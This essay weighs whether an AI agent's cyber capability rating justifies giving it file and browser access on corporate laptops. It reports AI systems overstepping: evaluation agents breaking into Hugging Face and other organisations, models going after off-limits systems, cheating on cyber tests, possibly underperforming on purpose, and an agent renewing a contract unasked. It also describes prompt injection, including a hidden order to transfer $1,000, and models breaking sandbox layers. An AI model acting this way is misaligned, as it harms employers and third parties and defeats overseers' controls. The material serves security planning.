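# Whether an AI agent's cyber capability rating justifies giving it file and browser access on corporate machines

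## What access an agent asks for on a work computer

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take actions on a computer as well as write text. With the right permissions, an agent can open a spreadsheet, fix a broken formula and save the file, whereas a chatbot can only explain the fix. Several companies now sell agents for office work, including OpenAI (ChatGPT Work) and Anthropic (Claude Cowork). The search company Perplexity has a rival that works across local folders, Mac applications and the web, as Business Standard reported in *Perplexity brings on-device AI workflow to Macs with 'Personal computer'*. All of these products need roughly the same permissions from an employer, which are to read and change files on staff computers and to use a web browser there.

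Employers have given software permissions of this kind for decades, but a warning from the developers themselves is new. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated one of its models as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, and said it applied the label because it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported.

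Seven months later, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the higher level, "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An employer would supply some of those tools and some of that access. OpenAI also markets the model for office work. According to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that Astra "can zip through spreadsheets, fill out forms, and navigate across web pages". OpenAI tells businesses in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model works through the applications people already use, with little preparation. Enterprise access was off by default at launch, so each corporate customer has to decide whether to switch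 it on.

Suppose a finance analyst wants a desktop agent to help review her company's costs. The agent would read a project folder on her laptop and collect figures from suppliers' websites. She has sent the request to the security team, which has seen the model's cyber capability rating.

### Model, harness and tools

The rating applies to the model, which is only one part of the system that would run for the analyst. A model by itself takes in text and images and produces text. Software called the harness connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine it works on. The harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools, such as "read a file" or "click on a page". The model responds with the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and the harness runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

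A harness may refuse some of those steps, but it doesn't necessarily confine the agent. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that isolation depends on where the agent runs and on the controls around it. Agents are usually isolated with a sandbox, an enforced boundary that limits the files, processes and network a program can reach. If an agent writes a script to add up prices, and a bug makes the script delete every file it can find, a sandbox limits the loss to the files someone put inside it.

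Where the harness runs varies between products, and sometimes within one. A local agent's harness runs on the laptop, but the model usually stays on the provider's servers, so the harness sends it prompts, file contents and tool results over the internet. ChatGPT Work can run locally in its desktop app, but OpenAI may still store messages and task context in the cloud, according to *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. On the web and on phones, the same product runs remotely and cannot directly open files on the user's computer. Administrators can turn the local and remote modes on or off separately.

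The name Claude Cowork covers quite different designs. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes the local one, in which the main loop and all file reads and writes run directly on the laptop. Shell commands and any code the model writes run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the hardware keeps separate from the real one. File access happens outside the virtual machine, so the app's own permission rules govern it.

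In the cloud design, the harness moves to a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that cannot reach the company's network. The analyst's folder, browser and screen remain on her laptop, and the Claude Desktop app connects the harness to them. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes the result as a surface in two parts, a place where the work runs, which may be remote, and a local bridge for files and screen. If she closes the app, the session continues without her files, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

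The cloud version protects the laptop from a bad script. But Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that isolation limits where the code runs, not what the agent can read or do through the access a user has granted. When the agent opens a contract in the connected folder, the contract is sent to Anthropic's servers, and the agent's edits are sent back.

### What file access covers

The analyst's task is mostly reading, but products tend to give an agent access to whole folders. In a folder that a user connects to Cowork, the agent can read, write and, after prompting the user, permanently delete files. Anthropic suggests creating a dedicated working folder for the agent and keeping backups.

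On an office laptop, the project folder may be a synced copy of one that a whole department shares through a service such as OneDrive or Google Drive. If the agent mistakenly overwrites a price sheet, the sync program can carry the mistake over to every colleague's copy. A document that an outside contractor adds to the shared folder also syncs to the laptop, where the agent may read it.

Permission to run commands is broader than permission to open files, because a command can start any program the account is allowed to start, including programs that copy files or contact other machines. Egress is traffic that leaves the agent's environment, such as a spreadsheet uploaded to a file-sharing site. OpenAI warns that a command shell combined with unrestricted egress can bypass controls set at a higher level. Local extensions deserve the same suspicion because, even when Cowork's main session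 runs in the cloud, they run on the user's own computer with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

Some files also give access to other machines or services. Programs often store keys and tokens, which a service accepts in place of a password, so that people don't have to log in every time. CyberArk's *How autonomous AI agents like OpenClaw are reshaping enterprise identity security* singles out SSH keys, which are used to connect to other machines, and plaintext settings files in which developers keep credentials. A finance analyst probably has fewer of these than a programmer, but her mail and storage programs are likely to keep tokens too. An agent that can run unconfined commands might come across these keys and tokens, though one confined to a single project folder should not.

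Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) analyzes a popular agent program that users install and run themselves. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a malicious add-on, a developer or the agent installs it, and the add-on collects the tokens and cached credentials it can reach. The attacker then uses them through legitimate interfaces, where the activity resembles normal automation. Microsoft concluded that OpenClaw does not belong on a standard workstation. OpenClaw has few built-in controls, so that conclusion does not automatically apply to Cowork or ChatGPT Work, but an attacker could also use tokens exposed through other agents to get into someone's mailbox.

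### What browser access covers

"Browser access" can mean several different kinds of access, and the analyst may not know which one she is asking for. OpenAI's desktop app offers two of them. Its built-in browser keeps its own cookies, the small records websites use to recognize returning users, and starts without the employee's logins. A separate extension works inside her regular Chrome browser and uses her existing profile, open tabs and signed-in sites, as OpenAI explains in *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

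Whether the agent's browser is signed in matters because whoever controls a session, or logged-in state, can act as the user. The analyst's agent doesn't need a session to read public price lists. In her own Chrome, it might also be able to reach the payroll system, the company's bank and her email, because she logged in that morning. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* presents this access as a convenience, and suggests having the agent read an internal dashboard or fill out a form on a site where the user is already signed in.

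A separate browser soon holds active logins if people sign in through it. OpenAI also has a cloud browser, which runs remotely and which the company's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes as a way to complete tasks on public websites. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that after the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone, the logins stayed active and could be used from a Mac. Some supplier prices may require a customer login, and the analyst would then have to create such a session on purpose.

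Vendors also offer a broader permission, computer use, which lets the agent view screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* reports that when Anthropic introduced computer use on the Mac in March 2026, the agent was supposed to try direct connections to applications first and control the screen only when it had no other way in. Even as a fallback, computer use removes limits that a security team might rely on. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no sandbox between the agent and what is on the screen. Through an approved application, the agent can change or delete files outside the connected folders, and the prompt before deletion does not apply.

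### Whose permissions the agent uses

On Windows, an agent normally has the permissions of the employee who starts it. Every running program carries an access token, which records the account it runs under and that account's rights. (This is different from the login tokens described above.) A new program gets its access token from whatever launched it, and Netwrix, a security company, notes that Windows makes no exception for AI. If the analyst can open the contracts archive, so can a local agent that she starts, unless another control blocks it.

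Administrators are a partial exception. Netwrix writes that an agent launched from an administrator's account runs with administrator rights. Delinea's *Securing Local AI Agents* explains more precisely that when Windows' User Account Control is on, an administrator's ordinary session runs on a reduced token, which the agent inherits. The agent starts without full rights but can request them just as the person who launched it can. Both companies sell products that restrict what programs may do, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the mechanism they describe is standard Windows behavior. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes coding agents as running in the user's session.

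An agent may inherit its user's access by default, but a company can choose otherwise. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes Copilot Actions, a Windows agent that runs under its own account. Such an agent typically gets access to certain standard folders or ones the user has shared with it, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*. In *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026), Microsoft announced more ways to separate agents from users, ranging from restrictions on a single process to separate sessions with distinct accounts to a disposable PC in the cloud. Some were still previews or plans at the time.

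A separate account also helps to establish who did what. When an agent uses an employee's identity, a log may show that a file was deleted under her name but not whether she or the agent deleted it. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) says that teams often fail to decide whether an agent acts as itself, as the user or as some mixture. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, thinks the two ends of that range are manageable, because an employee at the keyboard answers for what her agent does and a single-purpose service account has one known job. He sees more trouble in the middle, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

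### From permission to harm

Permissions determine what an agent is technically able to do. Its authority, meaning what it is allowed to do for a given task, is usually much narrower, and access tokens don't record it. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the limits, and the payment system would accept the transaction, but renewing commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would be expected to recognize the new commitment and escalate it, while conventional software would stop because the case fell outside its rules.

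In that story, the agent oversteps by itself, without an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks for a summary of her email, where one message contains text telling the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000. Such an attack needs an agent that reads outside material and can also take a damaging action. The analyst's request has the agent read outside material on every supplier website, and write access to her files or a signed-in browser would let it do damage. Anthropic trains its models to recognize such instructions and scans incoming content for them, but still puts the chance of a successful attack above zero.

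Security specialists have long called this weakness the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its rights on their behalf. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a scenario that fits this pattern. A company gives an agent broad rights so that it can install software updates. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Prompt injection can produce the same result remotely, when an attacker with no account at the analyst's company puts instructions in a web page and the analyst's agent follows them using its own account.

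The standard principle is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. A calendar bot, for example, should see only the meetings of the person who asked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider a bot that can see everyone's meetings a typical design mistake. Excess access often builds up gradually. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent read-only access, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and then grant broader access than the new job requires. Permissions that look modest individually can also be excessive in combination, as when an agent that reads confidential files gains the ability to send email.

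The blast radius is whatever an agent can still do within all the enforced limits. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself, but it has still read the sensitive records, and they may leak by another permitted path. An agent with full use of the analyst's account and everyday Chrome profile could damage or disclose nearly anything she can open, on the laptop or on any site where she is signed in. The same model, with the same rating, could do far less with only a copy of one folder and a browser that holds no logins, though it could still leak the folder's contents if it had a way to send them out.

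## What a cyber capability rating measures

GPT-6 Astra's rating, Critical, is the top level of a scale that OpenAI wrote for its own use. The company also runs or arranges most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached a level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and senior management can approve or reject the recommendation.

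The scale is meant to track "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If an agent wiped the finance department's shared folder or sent the payroll file to a stranger, the incident would be serious for the company but far below that threshold, and a model with no cyber rating could do either.

### High and Critical, clause by clause

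A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI worries that attacks that now take skilled people a lot of time would become easy to repeat, and that defenders would face many more of them. A model can qualify in either of two ways, neither of which requires it to invent a new kind of attack. It can automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets, or it can automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which roughly means flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

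Critical also has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can find zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched, and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) without human intervention. It must be able to do this for zero-days of every severity level and in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that the model can devise a novel strategy for a whole attack on a hardened target and carry it out, given only a high-level goal such as "Get this company's research data" rather than a list of steps.

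OpenAI describes High as a significant increase in existing risks and Critical as a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. But the definitions contain no numbers. They don't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defense must be to count as hardened, so two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about the level.

The label can also reflect different degrees of confidence. GPT-5.3-Codex was labeled High as a precaution. Astra was in a similar position in August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical and had assessed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further tests had persuaded the company that Astra met the Critical threshold. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in mid-November, is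 also rated Critical. A precautionary High is weaker evidence of skill than a High based on results, so a security team should check which kind it has been given.

The developer must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then concluded that they reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a launch. That judgment is separate from the rating, which measures what the model can do when safeguards don't stop it.

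### Ratings from other developers

Google DeepMind and Anthropic use their own frameworks rather than OpenAI's levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level if it helped attackers with high-impact attacks enough that the additional expected harm would be severe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, had no formal cyber threshold and called for continuing assessment instead. Both companies revise these documents, so a team considering a Gemini or Claude agent should read the version that applied when the model came out, along with the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes at release.

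OpenAI's "Critical" level and Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" have similar names but different definitions. OpenAI's top level depends on what a model can do with little or no human help, while Google DeepMind's 2025 wording depended on how much extra damage people could do with the model, so one model might meet the first test and miss the second. Anthropic's lack of a formal level was not evidence of how well Claude could hack. OpenAI's label therefore can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4.

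Shared tests are a better basis for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to attack. On a range called The Last Ones, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The US standards agency NIST describes that range as a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. These results are useful because AISI ran both models on the same network, but both models are now old and ten attempts is a small sample.

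Such comparisons are scarce for the newest models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a common way to grade jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. That standard would help buyers compare safeguards, but it would not put the companies' capability ratings on one scale.

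### The evidence behind GPT-6 Astra's rating

The most quoted result comes from ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It makes five attempts at each flaw and earns partial credit for progress. It earns full credit for a flaw if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

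OpenAI doesn't fully trust the 100% score. The flaws are public, and Astra's training data may have included descriptions of them. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published one it recalled. The benchmark also tests the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser's defenses. The scoring makes the 100% hard to compare with other results. When NIST used ExploitBench, it counted only code execution and reported that the most capable models in its comparison achieved it on 20 of 41 flaws on average, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

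OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. Astra achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The Italian website noze.it gives Astra's score as 39.0%, which is probably better evidence of skill than its score on the first set. During these tasks, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

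Sandbox Bench, another of OpenAI's tests, is more directly relevant to corporate machines. Its 22 targets are modeled on software that OpenAI uses internally as a first layer of containment, including programs that filter outgoing network traffic. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Astra did best against runtimes, the environments in which code executes, breaking four of five. It got past one of the three traffic filters. OpenAI points out that its own security doesn't depend on these components, because containers, operating systems and virtual machines surround them. An employer whose agent sits behind only one such layer would have less protection.

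OpenAI also ran longer assessments in which its experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code of its targets, web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the job). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the finished version, opening a single HTML file was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer.

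In the second assessment, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in under 12 hours. An agent on an office laptop usually starts with the same kind of account, so this result is closer to the analyst's case than any score on V8. However, Astra was working in a lab, with an explicit instruction to break the system and plenty of computing power.

Outside testers also found a large improvement, but with a limit that OpenAI's own assessments didn't show. The security lab Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely deployed database system and on an up-to-date mobile device, among other targets. But it solved none of the seven hardest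 challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its success rate on evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%.

Astra broke a hardened operating system in OpenAI's testing but no fully hardened target in Irregular's. The testers may mean different things by "hardened". Their conditions also differed, since Irregular kept its test environments off the public internet while OpenAI allowed web access. Irregular's difficulty levels are also predictions, and Astra did better on the challenges marked Hard (39%) than on those marked Medium (30%). So whether Astra can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" is open to argument. The answer makes little difference to an employer, because a model that can break into a current browser in 41 hours is a very capable hacker whether it is rated High or Critical.

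This kind of testing can overstate or understate a model's capability. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the goal by a shortcut can look more skilled than it is. AISI also found that measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on computing power, so a test with a low cap can miss what a patient attacker would achieve. A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's monitors did not catch Astra doing so when instructed, although this doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

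### The Zero Energy test

The strongest independent evidence is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, three months after the rating. It reported that both models had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended network with a built-in route for an attacker. Zero Energy has stronger defenses, and its designers did not deliberately include such a route.

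Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models to recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password and gave them no further guidance. AISI built the simulation over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete path to that goal. The network has separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own directory of accounts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

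*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the cyber range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the other one short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI had not expected any public model to complete the range in 2026.

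AISI noted many caveats. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onward. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although AISI had meant them to break in from outside first.

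Not all of these conditions helped the models. Real networks tend to contain old, half-forgotten systems, and Zero Energy had none. AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The router error probably matters most to anyone interested in attacks from the internet, because it removed part of the work such an attack requires. It matters less to a company deciding what to run on its own laptops, where the agent is already inside the network.

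In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He expects openly downloadable models to reach similar skill during 2027, and advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

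Zero Energy also differs from an office laptop in a way that makes the agent riskier for the employer. The models in the test started with a connection to the network but no domain credentials, meaning no account that the company's systems would accept. The finance analyst's agent would have her account from the start. But the tested models were given a machine set up for attacks and told to attack, whereas her agent would be working on a cost review with OpenAI's safeguards on.

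### The tested model and the product a company buys

OpenAI offers Astra with different levels of cyber safeguards. Ordinary business customers get the default version. Daybreak Blue is a trusted-access version for vetted security professionals, with looser limits on defensive work that resembles attacking. AISI's version had its cyber safeguards fully disabled. The charts OpenAI published with the Critical rating show Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so they don't describe the analyst's product either.

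The gap between configurations is very large. OpenAI measured how often its models completed proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and red-teaming tasks, which involve attacking a system, with permission, to test its defenses.

| Model and configuration | Proof-of-concept exploits completed | Red-teaming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% |
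| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% |

In the default configuration, the model rated Critical completed slightly less of this work than the model rated High, the opposite of what a buyer would expect from the ratings alone. Even with trusted access through Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test that included work outside the program's purpose.

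Still, refusing to write an exploit doesn't remove a model's ability to write one. The low default figures depend on refusal training and on classifiers that block dangerous output, and people try to defeat both. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated searches before launch found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. That is encouraging, but the firms had limited time, a constraint attackers won't face.

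An incident earlier in 2026 shows why alarming results should be reported with the configuration tested. Agents running a cyber evaluation for OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes, and believes from later testing that they would have prevented the breach. That is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, but because the safeguards were off, the incident does not show an employer what the agents would do in the default configuration.

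The analyst's security team can settle part of this by asking the vendor which configuration her account would have. If the company's security staff use Daybreak Blue, her account should stay on the default. She may still notice the safeguards. OpenAI warned at launch that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

### What the rating leaves out

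Even a perfectly accurate rating, for exactly the configuration on sale, would leave out much of what the team needs to know about an office agent:

- Whether it obeys limits. OpenAI tests separately whether Astra stays within its authorized scope, because a skilled hacker may be scrupulous and a poor one reckless.
- Whether it resists prompt injection. A model could exploit every flaw in ExploitBench and still follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a supplier's price list.
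- How often it makes ordinary mistakes. Overwriting the wrong spreadsheet takes no hacking skill, and neither does emailing the right one to the wrong person.
- How good the product's own controls are, since the rating covers only the model.

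## Whether a high rating counts for or against access

The security team reviewing the analyst's request now knows that her agent would run on a model with OpenAI's highest cyber rating. Its members could draw four conclusions from this. One might approve the request because the rating shows competence, and another might refuse it because the rating shows danger. A third might ignore the rating because an agent can only do what its permissions allow. A fourth might say that the rating helps determine how strong the agent's limits must be but doesn't settle whether to grant access.

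### Skill as a reason to grant access

The argument for access has two premises, and the second is much weaker than the first. The first is that a high cyber rating shows a model is good at long, difficult technical work. This is sound, since a model that can spend 15 hours finding its way through an unfamiliar network can probably fix a spreadsheet formula. The second is that such a model will make fewer mistakes in an office and be harder to fool.

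*Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation for the agent program OpenClaw, comes close to making this argument. It tells users to pick the newest and best model for any agent that can run tools or access files and networks. Its evidence comes from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the attacks worked 0.5% of the time on Opus (the most capable model), 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku (the smallest).

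The pattern did not hold across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the more capable models, but it had the worst result, 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion with older models. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. Neither competition measured hacking skill, so the results are even weaker evidence about a cyber rating than about general ability. They do give a buyer some reason to prefer a developer's best model to its cheapest one. Even with the best model, OpenClaw tells users to keep enforced limits around anything they couldn't accept losing.

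OpenAI's sales case for Astra doesn't depend on the cyber rating either. OpenAI cites an internal test of computer use in difficult business situations, where a model might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is relevant to the analyst's request regardless of how well Astra can hack. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and AISI found that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

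### Danger as a reason to refuse

The case for refusing access starts from the same skill. The model can break into well-defended systems, and on the analyst's laptop it would start inside the company's network. Nobody can guarantee that it will never overstep or follow an attacker's instructions, so the company should keep it out.

These premises are hard to dispute. An employer who installs an agent is deliberately giving it the kind of head start that the models in Zero Energy got by accident.

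Even so, the strictest official advice doesn't depend on a rating. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organizations to use agents, whatever model they run on, only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Under that advice, even a weak model couldn't open the payroll file, but Astra might be allowed to collect public price lists. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. A team could refuse the analyst's request on either ground without looking at the rating.

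A ban based on the rating alone could also lead the team to a worse choice. Suppose it rejects Astra, rated Critical, and approves GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High. Sol is less capable at hacking, but OpenAI found that without production safeguards it went after off-limits systems in 56% of one set of tests, while Astra never did. A ban also wouldn't affect outside attackers, who choose their own models. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying that openly downloadable models trail the best ones by only four to six months. The company would have to defend its network against that level of skill whether or not the analyst got her agent.

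### Permissions as the whole answer

The rating may seem irrelevant if a weak model can do serious damage with the payroll file and a strong one can do none without it. Mimecast's chief marketing officer argues roughly this in TechRadar's *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*. An agent runs on an employee's access rights, so the same agent poses a different level of risk with an analyst's account than with an administrator's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

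The column cites three incidents as evidence, all of which became public in the summer of 2026. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test. They chained a zero-day in a package manager (a program that installs other software), stolen credentials and a way to gain extra rights on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In the other two incidents, at Anthropic and Meta, the models went through openings people had left by misconfiguring the test environment. Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days* reports that three Claude models got into three real organizations using weak passwords and services that required no login. Two of those organizations learned of it only when Anthropic called.

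The column is probably right that ordinary companies have more weak passwords than exotic flaws, but the Hugging Face breach is also a counterexample to its argument. OpenAI had not given the models permission to enter another company's systems, and they got in because they could break the barriers in the way. In August, the NCSC likewise warned that agents may find weaknesses in the controls that confine them and so escape a sandbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

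Permissions limit what an agent can do only as long as something enforces them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners evidently agree, despite their sentence about privileges, because they also advise operators to assess how well an agent can evade security measures. That assessment would be unnecessary if permissions were enough.

### What hacking skill adds to the expected loss

A simple formula separates the parts of the disagreement:

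**Expected loss = number of unauthorized attempts × chance an attempt succeeds × harm**

An attempt is any action outside the agent's authority, whether an attacker's hidden text prompted it or the agent took it on its own initiative. The harm is the average loss from a successful attempt. Over a year, the product is the company's expected loss.

Hacking skill mainly raises the chance that an attack succeeds. Cyber tests show this fairly cleanly because testers tell every model to attack, so willingness to try doesn't vary much. For example, both Astra models beat Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Astra also did better on Irregular's tests with CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan a whole attack, carry it out and recover from setbacks. Sol's average success rate was 27%, and Astra's was 59%. On the easiest of Irregular's challenges with real software and hardware, Sol averaged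 14% and Astra 63%. On the hardest, both scored zero, so a strong enough barrier can still cancel out a large difference in skill.

An agent's cyber skill matters only when a security control blocks what it is trying to do. If the analyst's agent already has write access to a folder, it can delete every file there with an ordinary command, whatever its model's rating.

The invented numbers below illustrate how much depends on this distinction. "Outside the boundary" means the agent must break an enforced limit to cause the harm, for example by escaping a sandbox to reach the payroll system. "Inside the folder" means it can cause the harm with access it already has.

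| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the boundary, lower-rated model | 2 | 5% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Outside the boundary, higher-rated model | 2 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Outside the boundary, higher-rated model that attempts one-tenth as often | 0.2 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Inside the granted folder, either model | 2 | 100% | $20,000 | $40,000 |

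With equal numbers of attempts, the higher-rated model causes ten times the loss outside the boundary and the same loss inside the folder. Better conduct can offset the difference, but only if it improves as much as the skill did. The skilled model in the table is ten times as likely to succeed, so it breaks even outside the boundary only if it tries one-tenth as often. If it showed the same restraint inside the folder, the loss there would fall to $4,000 and its total loss would be $104,000, compared with $140,000 for the lower-rated model.

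The team could also strengthen the boundary. A better sandbox that cut the skilled model's chance of success from 50% to 5% would save $900,000 a year in the second row. It would save nothing in the last row, where the remedies are backups and a smaller folder.

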